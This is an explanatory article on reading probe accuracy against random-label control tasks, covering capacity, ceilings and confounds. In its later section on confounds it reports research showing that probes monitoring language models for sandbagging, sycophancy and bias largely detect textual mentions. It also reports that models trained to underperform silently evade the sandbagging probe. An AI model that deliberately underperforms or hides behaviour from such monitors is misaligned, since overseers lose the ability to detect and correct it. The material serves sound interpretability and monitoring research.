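# Reading a probe's real and control accuracy together, and reducing probe capacity when both are high

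## What a probe measures and why one accuracy is not enough

Probing tests what information a neural network's internal activations carry. A researcher picks a property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict it from the activations of one layer. High accuracy on examples outside the training set is not enough to show that the layer carries the property, though it is usually interpreted that way, because a probe with enough adjustable weights can also score well by memorising labels. Since 2019, researchers have been able to check for this by training the same probe again on random labels and comparing the two accuracies. If both are high, the result is hard to interpret, and researchers usually reduce the probe's ability to memorise and measure again.

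### Training a classifier on a frozen layer

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The list a layer produces for an input, or for a single word of an input text, is the layer representation of that input or word. This vector often has hundreds or thousands of entries, and nobody can tell what it encodes by looking at it.

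A word type is a vocabulary item, and a word token is one occurrence of it, so "a long run" and "they run daily" contain two tokens of the type "run". A network that uses context produces different vectors for the two tokens, and a probe can test whether those vectors encode that the first is a noun and the second a verb.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) named such classifiers "probes". They fitted one to each of many layers in image-recognition networks and compared the probes to thermometers that measure temperature in many places at once. Each probe was meant to test whether a given part of the network holds any information about a given factor. Ettinger and colleagues and Shi and colleagues, two groups working on language, independently arrived at linear probes in the same year. In the review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov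 traces the idea back to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on fixed word vectors.

The researcher runs the trained network over a set of inputs, stores the chosen layer's vector for each one, and pairs each vector with a label for the property. The researcher then trains the probe on part of this labelled set and keeps the network frozen, so training changes only the probe's weights. Alain and Bengio blocked the training signal from flowing back into the network because it would have altered the network they had set out to study.

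The simplest probe is linear. For a layer representation h it computes

ŷ = softmax(Ah + b)

where A is a matrix of weights with one row per label, b is a vector with one offset per label, and softmax converts the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. The probe's prediction is the label with the highest probability. With 45 part-of-speech tags and a vector of 1,000 numbers, A holds 45,000 weights. A linear probe adds up the evidence from each number in h separately.

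An MLP probe (short for multi-layer perceptron) puts a hidden layer in between. With one hidden layer, and with the offsets left out for brevity, it computes

ŷ = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

where g is a nonlinear function, usually the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The first matrix, W₁, turns h into a set of hidden values, and W₂ turns those into scores for the labels. With 1,000 hidden units the probe in the example above has 1,045,000 weights, about 23 times as many as the linear one. The nonlinearity also lets a hidden unit respond to a combination of features in h, where a linear probe can only sum their separate contributions.

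After training, the probe predicts labels for vectors it was not trained on, and the percentage it gets right is its held-out accuracy. When the labels are those of the property under study, this is the real task, and the held-out accuracy is the real accuracy.

Real accuracy measures how easily a classifier can use the information in a layer, not how much information the layer contains. Alain and Bengio point out that no layer can contain more information about the input than the layer before it. Yet when they probed ResNet-50, an image classifier, the error of their linear probes fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the last block. The deeper layers had less information but presented it in a form that a linear classifier could use. They compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the image file's bytes. The printout holds more information, but a person could recognize the lion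 in time to run only from the photograph. How easy the information is to use therefore depends on the classifier, which is one problem with relying on a single accuracy.

### Two explanations of one high score

In Belinkov's formal account, a probing score depends on the network, the probe, and the data used to train each. Researchers usually want to draw a conclusion about the network alone. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, ask whether high accuracy shows that the representation encodes the structure or just that the probe has learned the task. They add that if a representation preserves everything in the input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from it, given a large enough training set. Hewitt's accompanying web post, Stanford NLP's *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, compares this to training a network to classify a camera's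 pictures, which nobody would take as evidence that the camera learned to classify images.

Hewitt's post also explains what a probing experiment tests. The hypothesis is that the representation has features that predict the property, that a particular family of functions can access them after a particular kind of training on a particular dataset, that the result generalises to held-out examples, and that it beats a baseline representation. The function family, training method and dataset concern the probe, so changing any of them can change the score even when the network stays the same.

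A toy language from the same post shows how a probe can hide a gap in a representation. The vocabulary is a, b, c and so on, and linguists have sorted its words into three parts of speech, Q, R and S. The representation of each word is a single symbol, M or N. With only two symbols for three tags, something has to give. Suppose M goes with the Q words, and N with both the R words and the S words:

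| Word | True tag | Symbol | Prediction from the symbol alone | Prediction from symbol and word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Q | M | Q | Q |
| b | R | N | R | R |
| c | S | N | R | S |

If the language has 300 equally common words, 100 for each tag, the best a probe can do from the symbol alone is answer Q for every M and the same tag, R or S, for every N. That probe gets 200 of the 300 words right, or 67%, and all its errors are on N words, because the representation doesn't separate R from S.

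Real layer representations are vectors that usually carry the identity of the word along with much else. If the probe receives the word as well as the symbol, it can learn during training that b is an R word, that c is an S word, and so on for the other 198 words that share the symbol N. Its accuracy then rises to 100%, although M and N still do not separate R from S. The probe learned that distinction from the training labels, which cannot be seen from the accuracy alone. Hewitt calls this the probe confounder problem, in which a probe detects signals unrelated to the property and uses its supervision to memorise arbitrary outputs for them.

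The held-out test does not catch such memorising because its sentences, though new, consist mostly of words that also appear in training. A new occurrence of b is a new token of the same word type, so the probe can apply what it learned about b in training.

Something similar may happen in English. Hewitt and Liang compared the mistakes of linear and MLP probes trained to predict parts of speech. The MLP probes often tagged "Systems" in the company name "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, where the correct tag was singular. The linear probes made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang guess that the MLP probes combined separate signals for "plural" and "proper noun" into a category that the representation itself did not contain. They did not test this hypothesis further, but an MLP's hidden layer could combine signals in this way.

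An older safeguard is to train the same probe on a baseline, such as the representations of a network with random weights, and see how much better it does on those of the trained network. The baseline score shows how much of the probe's accuracy was available before the network had learned anything from context, but it doesn't directly measure how much the probe can memorise.

### A second accuracy from random labels

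Hewitt and Liang's proposal was to measure the memorising directly. They train the same kind of probe again, on the same inputs and with the same set of possible labels, except that a random draw now decides which label each word type gets. This is a control task, and the probe's held-out accuracy at it is the control accuracy. No network can have learned the random assignments in advance, so whatever the probe scores above chance on them, it has had to learn for itself. The difference between the two scores is the selectivity:

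selectivity = real accuracy − control accuracy

To calculate selectivity in the toy language, we assign the tags Q, R and S to the 300 words at random. The probe that receives both the word and the symbol learns the new assignments and scores 100% again, so its selectivity is zero. For the probe that receives only the symbol, M and N each now cover a nearly even mixture of all three tags, so its control accuracy is a little over a third and its selectivity is about 30 points. This second probe has lower real accuracy but is the better guide to what the symbols encode. However, M and N separate Q from the other tags in both experiments, so the first probe's zero selectivity did not mean that the representation contained no information about the tags.

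Actual probes differ in the same way. On vectors from ELMo, a 2018 language model, Hewitt and Liang's linear and MLP probes were within 0.1 points of each other in real accuracy but more than 21 points apart in control accuracy. This is why they prefer to think of probes as craftspeople. The quality of a piece of craft depends on both the material and the skill of the person who worked it, whereas a thermometer's reading is supposed to depend only on what it touches.

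Researchers used random labels as a yardstick before they applied them to probing. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on true labels and then on random ones, and were surprised that several properties of the training process hardly changed. Alain and Bengio knew of this result and warned that if a probe could fit random labels, its measurements would be "entirely meaningless". They suggested reducing the number of features the probe receives. Hewitt and Liang developed a way to measure the problem and report it as a number.

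Control accuracy measures the probe's capacity, meaning how many arbitrary assignments of labels to inputs it can learn. Capacity depends on more than the number of weights. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) distinguish the functions that a network could express with some setting of its weights from those that a given training procedure can reach, and call the second set its effective capacity. More hidden units and longer training both enlarge this set. Arpit and colleagues also found that well-tuned regularisation, meaning constraints such as a penalty on large weights, can make noise harder to memorise without spoiling performance on real data.

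*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun et al., 2019) defines a similar measure, "effective model complexity", as the largest number of training samples on which a procedure still reaches, on average, close to zero training error. This number depends on the architecture, the training procedure and the data distribution. If the labels are random, it is the number of arbitrary labels the procedure can fit, which is very nearly capacity in the sense that matters for probes.

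A probe's capacity therefore depends on its architecture, the penalty on its weights, the amount of training data and the length of training. Two probes with the same formula can differ widely in capacity if one trains for 1,500 steps and the other for 100,000. Capacity also depends on the layer, because a probe can memorise labels for words only to the extent that the layer's vectors let it tell the words apart. A control accuracy therefore applies only to the specific probe, training setup and layer it was measured on.

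A probe shows only that a classifier can decode a property from a layer. Neither the real accuracy, the control accuracy, nor the difference between them shows that the network uses the property. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) gives an example from small transformers trained on strings of nested brackets. The nesting depth was decodable, but removing the directions that encoded it did not reduce performance on the harder test sets. By contrast, masking a single attention link, from a closing bracket to its partner, cut accuracy by about 97 percentage points.

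Researchers still commonly use selectivity for the narrower question of what a layer makes decodable. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) tracks twelve lexical, syntactic and semantic properties across 19 stages of training in two language models. It defines decodability as selectivity, so every point on its curves already has the control score subtracted. Control labels can also be based on something other than words. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) bases them on a state's position in a model's chain of reasoning, because a probe could exploit position in that setting.

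*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, November 2026), a large survey of interpretability research, lists control-task baselines first among its standards for probing studies, followed by using the least expressive probe that suffices. The survey treats a low selectivity score as leaving open whether the probe relied on task-relevant structure or on spurious features, and does not conclude from it that the property is absent from the layer.

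## Making control labels that can reveal memorisation

A control task can reveal memorisation only if memorising raises the held-out score, so whatever the probe memorises in training must reappear in the test set with the same label. Hewitt and Liang attach random labels to word types because words recur across the two sets. Some recent studies instead shuffle labels across individual examples, which is simpler but removes the repetition that the control task depends on.

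### One random label per word type

To build a type-level control for part-of-speech tagging, a researcher goes through four steps:

1. List every word type in the corpus, including those that occur only in the test set.
2. Count how often each tag occurs among the real labels, and draw one tag for each word type at random with those frequencies.
3. Replace the real tag of every word token with the tag drawn for its type, in the training, validation and test sets alike.
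4. Train the same kind of probe with the same settings on the relabelled training set, and score it on the relabelled test set.

The table applies this to two short sentences, and adds a per-example shuffle of the same six real tags for comparison.

| Sentence | Word token | Real tag | Type-level control | Per-example shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a long run | a | determiner | verb | noun |
| | long | adjective | noun | adverb |
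| | run | noun | adverb | verb |
| they run daily | they | pronoun | determiner | adjective |
| | run | verb | adverb | determiner |
| | daily | adverb | noun | pronoun |

Under the type-level control, "run" is tagged as an adverb in both sentences, so a probe that learned this from the first can get the second right. To do so, it has to identify the word from its vector and produce that word's tag. It has to memorise each word's tag separately, because the tags are drawn independently and the tag for "run" gives no hint about the tag for "walk".

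Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, followed this recipe for MasakhaPOS, a part-of-speech dataset they used to probe models in six languages. They drew one mapping from words to tags and used it to re-annotate all three parts of the data. A new mapping for the test set would have made the control useless, because nothing learned in training would have applied to the test set.

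Drawing control tags from the real tag frequencies keeps the floors of the two tasks close, though Hewitt and Liang note that the exact distribution isn't crucial. On average, each tag covers the same share of tokens in the control as in the real task, but a single draw can differ from this average because a few very common words make up much of any text. If "the" accounts for 5% of the tokens and is assigned a rare tag, that tag now covers at least 5% of the corpus. The balance is therefore worth checking after the draw, and the control is worth repeating with several draws.

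### Random rules for dependency edges

Some tasks have no fixed set of labels to draw from. In dependency edge prediction, the probe predicts the position of each word's head, the word it depends on grammatically. In "dogs chase cats", the head of "dogs" is "chase", so the correct label for "dogs" is 2. Assigning each word type a random position would not work, because a type assigned position 9 would have no valid answer in a six-word sentence.

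Hewitt and Liang instead draw a rule for each word type, with equal probability, from three that work at any sentence length:

- attach to self: the answer is the token's own position;
- attach to first: the answer is position 1;
- attach to last: the answer is the last position in the sentence.

Take the sentence "dogs chase cats because cats run". Suppose we randomly assign "last" to "dogs" and "because", "first" to "chase" and "run", and "self" to "cats". The correct answers are then 6, 1, 3, 6, 5 and 1. The two tokens of "cats" have different answers but follow the same rule, so the probe has to memorise each word's rule. These answers do not form a grammatical tree, but they don't need to, because Hewitt and Liang score each word separately in the real task too.

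The control's answers are distributed less like the real ones here than in part-of-speech tagging. A word's real head can be anywhere in the sentence, while the control answer is always in one of three places, so a probe that always points to the first word is right about a third of the time. The control may even be easier than the real task. Hewitt and Liang's MLP probe with one hidden layer scored 93.0% on the control and 92.3% on the real edges, a selectivity of −0.7. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how the control is designed, and figures from differently built controls are not directly comparable.

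### The ceiling on control accuracy

Even a probe that memorises perfectly cannot reach 100% on a type-level control if the test set contains words that never occurred in training. The probe has no way to know which tags those words drew, so it has to guess. Hewitt and Liang give the ceiling in a sentence, which as a formula is:

ceiling = s + (1 − s) × c

Here s is the share of test tokens whose word type also occurs in the training set, and c is the accuracy of guessing on the rest. The best guess is always the most frequent label, so c is that label's frequency. Suppose that 95% of the test tokens belong to types seen in training and that the most frequent label covers 13% of tokens. Then

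ceiling = 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.13 = 0.9565

or about 95.7%. The floor is 13%, so all control accuracies on this task should fall between roughly 13% and 95.7%. A plain lookup table from words to tags would score 95.7%.

The real task does not have this limit, because a probe can recognise a noun it has never seen if the layer marks nouns consistently. This difference slightly inflates selectivity. A probe with 97.3% real accuracy that memorised every control label it could would still have a selectivity of 1.6 points, entirely because of unseen words. Shrinking the training set also lowers the ceiling on control accuracy, because fewer of the test words then appear in training. Control accuracy is easier to judge when reported with both its floor and its ceiling.

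### The blind spot of per-example shuffles

In the last column of the table above, "run" is labelled a verb in one sentence and a determiner in the other. Each token received its label separately, so memorising the label of one "run" doesn't help a probe predict the label of the next. No test token has a label that the probe could have learned in training, so the share s in the formula is zero and the ceiling equals the floor.

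This holds for a probe of any size. Suppose a probe predicts label y for a share q(y) of the test examples, and a share p(y) of them actually have that label. Because the shuffled labels are independent of the vectors, the expected accuracy is the sum of q(y) × p(y) over all labels. With three equally common labels, that sum is always one third. If some labels are more common than others, it is highest when the probe always predicts the most common one.

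A flexible probe may score lower than a simple one. If 80% of the labels are "no" and 20% are "yes", a probe too weak to fit the shuffled training labels will always predict "no" and score 80%. A probe that fits them closely will predict "yes" about a fifth of the time, but with no relation to the test labels, and score around 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. A researcher who computed selectivity from these two scores would conclude that the probe that memorised more was more selective.

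Huq, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Before Answering*, ran a control of this kind. They trained linear probes on language models that answer questions from retrieved documents, to predict whether the documents were sufficient, insufficient or contradictory. For thirteen models, they also trained probes on shuffled labels. Accuracy on these models ranged from 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels and averaged 0.332 with the shuffled labels (standard deviation 0.013). They take the gap as a sign that the probes depend on meaningful labels and are not "simply separating arbitrary classes".

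The shuffle does not support the second half of that conclusion. The three classes are equally common, so any probe would have scored about 0.333, even one with millions of weights that had memorised every training label. The spread is also what guessing would produce, since accuracy from guessing on 1,435 test examples varies by about 0.012 from run to run. The shuffle can still reveal mistakes in the experiment. For example, the score could have risen above one third if copies of the same example, with the same label, had ended up in both the training and the test set.

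Other parts of the study are better evidence against memorisation. Huq and colleagues built one example of each class from every question, so knowing the question does not help predict the class, and they kept all three examples on the same side of the split. They also trained a classifier on the words of the questions and documents instead of activations, and it scored only 0.356. If the probes' scores had come from looking up individual words, this classifier should have done much better.

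### Training accuracy and Cover's theorem

A probe's accuracy on the shuffled examples it was trained on depends on how much it can memorise. Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of accuracy in their experiments with random labels on images. Instructions for probing do not always distinguish it from held-out accuracy. Bau Lab's *Tutorial* on probes, for example, recommends randomising the labels of the training set and treats high accuracy as a sign of overfitting, but does not specify which accuracy to look at. Held-out accuracy will be near chance for every probe, and in many probing experiments training accuracy will be near 100% for almost every probe, so often neither will show which probes can memorise more.

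The reason is a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965. As Levin (2026), in *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space*, presents it, the theorem counts the ways of dividing N points into two classes that a single hyperplane can separate. A hyperplane is the equivalent of a straight line in a space of n dimensions, and it is also the boundary that a linear probe draws between two labels. The number is

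C(N, n) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose n−1) ]

where "a choose b" is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. The points must be in general position, which here means that no set of n or fewer of them is linearly dependent. The formula counts hyperplanes through the origin. A probe with an offset b can also use hyperplanes that miss the origin, which has the same effect as one extra dimension.

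You can check the formula by hand on the four corners of a square. The corners lie in two dimensions and the offset adds a third, so n is 3 and the formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to label four points with two labels, and a line can separate all but two of them. In those two, diagonally opposite corners share a label and adjacent corners differ. Levin reports the same count from logic, where a single threshold unit can compute 14 of the 16 functions of two binary inputs.

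Suppose a linear probe is trained on 2,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers each, so N is 2,000 and n is 4,096. Because N is smaller than n, the sum in the brackets includes (1,999 choose k) for every k from 0 to 1,999, so it equals 2¹⁹⁹⁹. Doubling it gives 2²⁰⁰⁰, the number of ways to put two labels on 2,000 points, so the probe can fit any labelling, including a random shuffle. The same is true with more than two labels, because each row of the probe's weight matrix then has 4,096 adjustable numbers and only 2,000 conditions to meet.

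A hyperplane can separate exactly half of all labellings of N points in n dimensions when N = 2n, or 8,192 points in 4,096 dimensions. In a space this large, the share rises to nearly all labellings with somewhat fewer points and falls to almost none with somewhat more. A researcher with a few thousand examples can therefore expect even a linear probe to reach 100% training accuracy on shuffled labels, unless a strong weight penalty or a short training run prevents it from finding the solution. That score does not distinguish a linear probe from a much larger one.

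The training score does separate weak probes from strong ones when there are far more examples than dimensions. Hewitt and Liang trained on 39,832 sentences, which contain hundreds of thousands of word tokens, too many for any linear probe to fit a separate random label to each. The theorem also doesn't apply if vectors repeat. In a layer that does not use context, every token of "run" has the same vector, so no probe can give two of those tokens different labels.

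Even where training accuracy is informative, it measures memorisation of individual training examples, which does not help on new ones. Memorisation can inflate held-out accuracy on the real task only if the memorised item, such as a word, also appears in the test set.

### Shuffled sequences and labels tied to position

Positions in a string can recur across examples, just as words can. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, probed small networks that track a changing state, such as how many brackets are open at each point in a string. Every position has its own label, so each string has a series of labels. For the control, Jiang moved each series intact to a different string. The labels then no longer match the strings, but the typical labels for each position stay the same.

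A probe that can tell positions apart can use those typical labels. In one of Jiang's tasks, the network combines a series of permutations and the state can take six values, but only two are possible at the first position. The relevant baseline is therefore the score from guessing the most frequent label at each position. For that task, the baseline was 0.1771, slightly above one in six, and the control averages were between 0.1747 and 0.1788. For bracket depth, the baseline was 0.2423 and the control averages were between 0.2415 and 0.2432, while the real probes reached 1.000.

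These results rule out position as the source of the real scores. They don't measure the probe's capacity, because no probe of any size could be expected to beat the baseline on strings it had not seen. Jiang nevertheless reports them as a test of selectivity. Jiang assigned whole strings to either the training or the test set, so memorising complete strings would not have helped on the real task. But the beginnings of strings recur. Jiang's parity task uses strings of zeros and ones, so the first five symbols can take only 32 forms, and a probe could memorise the answer for each. A control with one random label for each short beginning would measure how well the probe can do that.

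*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* uses both a shuffle and a control that can detect memorisation. Its probes take a language model's activations during step-by-step reasoning as input. An activation vector is labelled "recovering" if inserting it into a run without reasoning leads the model to the correct answer, and "failed" otherwise. Vectors from early positions in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could score well by detecting a vector's position and predicting the success rate there.

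One of the two controls gives every position a fixed random label, drawn so that the overall success rate stays the same. This is the type-level construction with positions in place of words. The test questions are new, but their reasoning contains the same positions, so a probe that memorised the labels can reuse them. The other control shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but nothing else. Both control probes use the weight penalty that the researchers chose for the real probe.

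Each score is the probability that the probe ranks a random recovering vector above a random failed one, averaged over 25 tasks, so chance is 0.5 regardless of the balance of labels.

| Labels | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| One random label per position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The middle row shows that these linear probes can memorise labels for positions to some extent. The last row shows that they had little to gain from doing so, since using the positions' actual success rates gets only three to five points above chance. The two controls together make a much stronger case than either would alone, but only about position. The same words and symbols also recur across chains of reasoning, and neither control measures how much a probe could gain by recognising them.

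The study also trained probes on one task and tested them on another, but without the control that used random labels per position. It drew those labels separately for each task, so memorising one task's labels would not help a probe predict another's, and the control could not have revealed memorisation.

### Splits that keep word types apart

Instead of measuring memorisation, an experiment can prevent it from helping the probe on the test set. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how often a given letter occurs in a word. They split the data by word type, so no test word appeared in training. A probe that memorised the count for each training word would score at chance on the test words, so Datta and colleagues conclude that control tasks do not apply to their experiment.

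For whole words, they are right. With such a split, s is zero and the ceiling of a type-level control equals its floor, so running one would be pointless. But the split only guards against memorising the units it keeps apart. Language models break many words into pieces, and for these Datta and colleagues probed the vector of the last piece. If "happiness" and "kindness" both end in the piece "ness", a probe that memorises "two s's" for that piece from one word in training will be right about the other in the test. They reply, correctly, that the full count depends on the whole combination of pieces, which is new each time, but knowing one piece can still lift a probe well above chance. Their argument is stronger for another version they ran, in which the probe predicts the count within a single piece and no piece occurs in both training and test.

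Related words can also land on different sides of the split. "Apple" and "apples" are different word types, but they contain the same number of p's and probably have similar vectors, so a probe could carry a memorised answer from one to the other. Datta and colleagues add that their probe is linear and so has little capacity to memorise. That helps, but linear probes can still memorise. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 71.2% on the part-of-speech control.

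Unlike a type-level control, splitting by type also changes the real task. This matters little for letter counting, which works equally well with any set of words. It matters more for part-of-speech tagging, where a few words such as "the" and "a" make up most of the determiners in a text. A split by type would put each of these words entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set, so the real accuracy would apply to an unusual sample of the language.

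### Choosing the unit

A suitable unit for the random labels can be hard to find. Aduah and Meyer built a control for part-of-speech tagging but not for their other two tasks, classifying news articles by topic and finding names. They considered control tasks inapplicable to topic classification because these assign labels to words, not whole texts. Names can be several words long, and they saw no obvious way to extend the method to such spans. For both tasks, they used comparisons with untrained networks instead.

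The position-based controls show that the unit need not be a word. For names, a researcher could give each distinct name one random category and use it wherever that name occurs. Whole articles are harder because each one normally occurs only once. If nothing larger than a word recurs, giving whole articles random labels amounts to shuffling the labels example by example, and a low held-out score on them is no evidence that the probe cannot memorise.

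The balance of labels matters most for rare properties. Suppose a property is present in 2% of tokens, so a probe that always predicts "absent" is right 98% of the time. If the real accuracy is 98.5% and the researcher draws control labels with equal odds, the control accuracy might be 70%, for an apparent selectivity of 28.5 points. But on the real task the probe is only half a point more accurate than constant guessing. Nearly all of the selectivity comes from comparing a task where constant guessing is 98% accurate with one where it is about 50% accurate.

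A control should therefore assign one random label to each unit that the probe could memorise and that appears in both the training and test data. These labels should be drawn in the same proportions as the real ones.

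## Reading the four combinations of real and control accuracy

A probing experiment with a control task produces two accuracies, and each can be high or low. Hewitt and Liang name only one of the four combinations, calling a probe selective if its real accuracy is high and its control accuracy is low. The table extends their reasoning to the other three.

| Real accuracy | Control accuracy | What the result supports | What else could produce it | What to check next |
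|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The layer makes the property easy to decode | A confound, such as text length or format | A classifier trained on surface features; the same probe on an untrained network |
| High | High | The probe can predict the property, by unknown means | Memorised words, a decodable property, or both | A probe with less capacity |
| Low | Low | This probe cannot decode the property with this data | A weak probe, too little data or a bug | A property that the layer is known to carry; more data; a more flexible probe |
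| Low | High | The layer identifies words but does not make the property easy to decode | A control that is easier than the real task | A later layer; a harder control |

### The default probes on ELMo

Hewitt and Liang's main experiment used the Penn Treebank, a set of English sentences annotated with grammatical structure and 45 part-of-speech tags. The vectors came from the first of ELMo's two context-sensitive layers. The default MLP probes had 1,000 units in each hidden layer, and no default probe used a weight penalty or other regularisation. Training ran for at most 100,000 steps, about 40 passes through the data, and ended early if the loss on a separate development set stopped improving. The accuracies below are for that development set. For dependency edges, a bilinear probe replaces the linear one. It scores each pair of words by combining their vectors through a single weight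 matrix.

| Task | Probe | Real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The linear part-of-speech probe comes closest to the selective case, while the MLP on the same task is clearly high/high. The one-hidden-layer MLP for dependency edges is also high/high, even though its control accuracy is higher than its real accuracy. This negative selectivity does not mean that ELMo does not encode syntax, since the control task may be easier than the real one.

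Adding a second hidden layer to the probe raised real accuracy on dependency edges by 1.6 points and lowered control accuracy by 1.0. A larger probe therefore does not always memorise more, which is a reason to measure control accuracy instead of inferring it from the architecture.

### High and low relative to a floor and a ceiling

Whether an accuracy counts as high depends on which scores are possible on the task. In Jiang's experiments with small networks, 0.50 is exactly what guessing earns on the parity task, but it would be almost three times the guessing score of 0.1771 on the permutation task. To put two accuracies on a common scale, a researcher can calculate how far each one lies between its own floor and ceiling:

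scaled accuracy = (accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe that only guesses gets 0, and a probe that does as well as the task allows gets 1.

For the part-of-speech probes, we can reuse the 13% floor and 95.7% control ceiling from the worked example in the previous section, and assume a ceiling of 100% for the real task. These values are illustrative, but the control ceiling cannot be much lower, because Hewitt and Liang's MLP probe reached 95.5% on the control when given vectors from an untrained network for the same text.

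| Probe | Real accuracy, scaled | Control accuracy, scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 0.97 | 0.96 |

On this scale, the MLP's selectivity of 4.5 points falls to almost zero. Most of it came from test words missing from the training set. The linear probe got 70% of the way from guessing to perfect memorisation, so its control accuracy isn't especially low. Its result lies somewhere between high/low and high/high. Many results fall between cells in this way, and there is no agreed boundary between high and low.

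The two tasks can also have different baseline accuracies. Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, trained linear probes on five versions of a vision-language model to predict the answers to 191 multiple-choice questions about images. For the control task, they gave each question a random letter from A to D with equal odds, so guessing is right 25% of the time. In the real task, A is correct for 71 of the 191 questions, so a probe that always predicts A scores 37%.

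At the position where the model produces its answer, all five probes had a selectivity above 25 points. But the weakest probe had a real accuracy of 48.7%, only 11.5 points better than always predicting A, and about half of its selectivity came from the difference between the real and control tasks' floors. Each question also occurs only once, so the control could not have detected memorisation.

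### High real accuracy and low control accuracy

High real accuracy with low control accuracy makes it unlikely that the probe scored well by memorising the units the control labels were attached to, such as words. Barez and colleagues also take high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Comparison with random labels cannot establish this, because randomising the labels breaks the inputs' link to everything that accompanies the property in the dataset, as well as to the property itself.

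Suppose a researcher probes for deception with a dataset in which the deceptive texts are longer than the honest ones. A probe that detects only length will score well on the real labels but badly on random labels, which have nothing to do with length. The result is high/low, even though the probe has not detected deception.

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) tests for a confound of this kind in probes that monitor language models for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy and bias. In many test cases the text itself reveals the behaviour, for instance because the system prompt contains an instruction to behave that way or because the model mentions the behaviour in its reasoning. When the researchers removed this evidence, the probes' AUROC fell by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example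 above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

The researchers also trained models to behave in these ways without ever mentioning it. The bias probe scored 0.58 on these models, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation, and the sandbagging probe scored 0.51, compared with 0.89. The sandbagging probe had apparently learned to detect little besides talk of sandbagging. Random labels would not have revealed this, because they are unrelated to both the talk and the behaviour.

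A probe can also pick up a property of the prompt when the researcher is interested in a property of the model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes probes that predict which prompts lead a 70-billion-parameter model to give an unusual type of response. The best layer reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) of 0.866, and from layer 16 onward the probes beat all 200 runs with shuffled labels. The researchers then trained the same kind of probe on a one-billion-parameter model that never gave such responses. This probe reached 0.72, probably because the prompts that lead to the unusual responses are more ambiguous and any competent model represents that ambiguity. Only the remaining margin of about 14 points is therefore evidence specific to the large model, and the researchers note that even some of this may come from the large model representing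 the same prompts in more detail.

Removing a confound afterwards is hard if it coincides with the property being probed. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) probed a language model for three types of reasoning, using one benchmark for each. Their linear probes were 100% accurate, but accuracy fell to chance when the team subtracted from the activations whatever could be predicted from the source benchmark, number of answer options and response length. Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the separation was entirely due to format.

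The result shows that the original accuracy was no evidence of separate reasoning types. But each type of reasoning came from exactly one benchmark, so subtracting the source also subtracts the type of reasoning. A linear probe's accuracy would have fallen to chance whether the probe had relied on format or on reasoning. Telling the two apart would require a dataset with several types of reasoning in the same format, or the same type in several formats.

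A known confound is easier to deal with before training. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) compares benchmark questions with ordinary user messages, but the median question had 248 characters and the median message only 113. The researchers sorted the questions into 30 bins by length and drew the same number of messages for each bin, which gave them 1,076 texts of each kind with similar lengths.

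If the researcher does not know which confound to look for, a classifier trained on the text alone gives a useful baseline. *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends pairing a random-label control with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences. Such baselines can score far above chance. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) probes for the level of thinking that a question demands, on a six-level scale from educational theory. A classifier that used only weighted word counts reached 73% accuracy, where chance is 16.7%. A probe on this dataset could therefore have a selectivity above 50 points using vocabulary alone.

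Researchers can also design control labels to preserve a suspected confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* did this by shuffling labels within positions. All 50 of its main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so none of them relied on position alone.

Even without a confound, a high/low result does not show that the network learned the property. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a linear probe can decode almost any smoothly varying property from a layer with enough random features. In their simulation, they generated each input from two hidden numbers and trained a linear probe to recover those numbers from the output of a small network. When the network had about 100 units, the probe recovered them almost perfectly whether the network's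 weights were trained or random.

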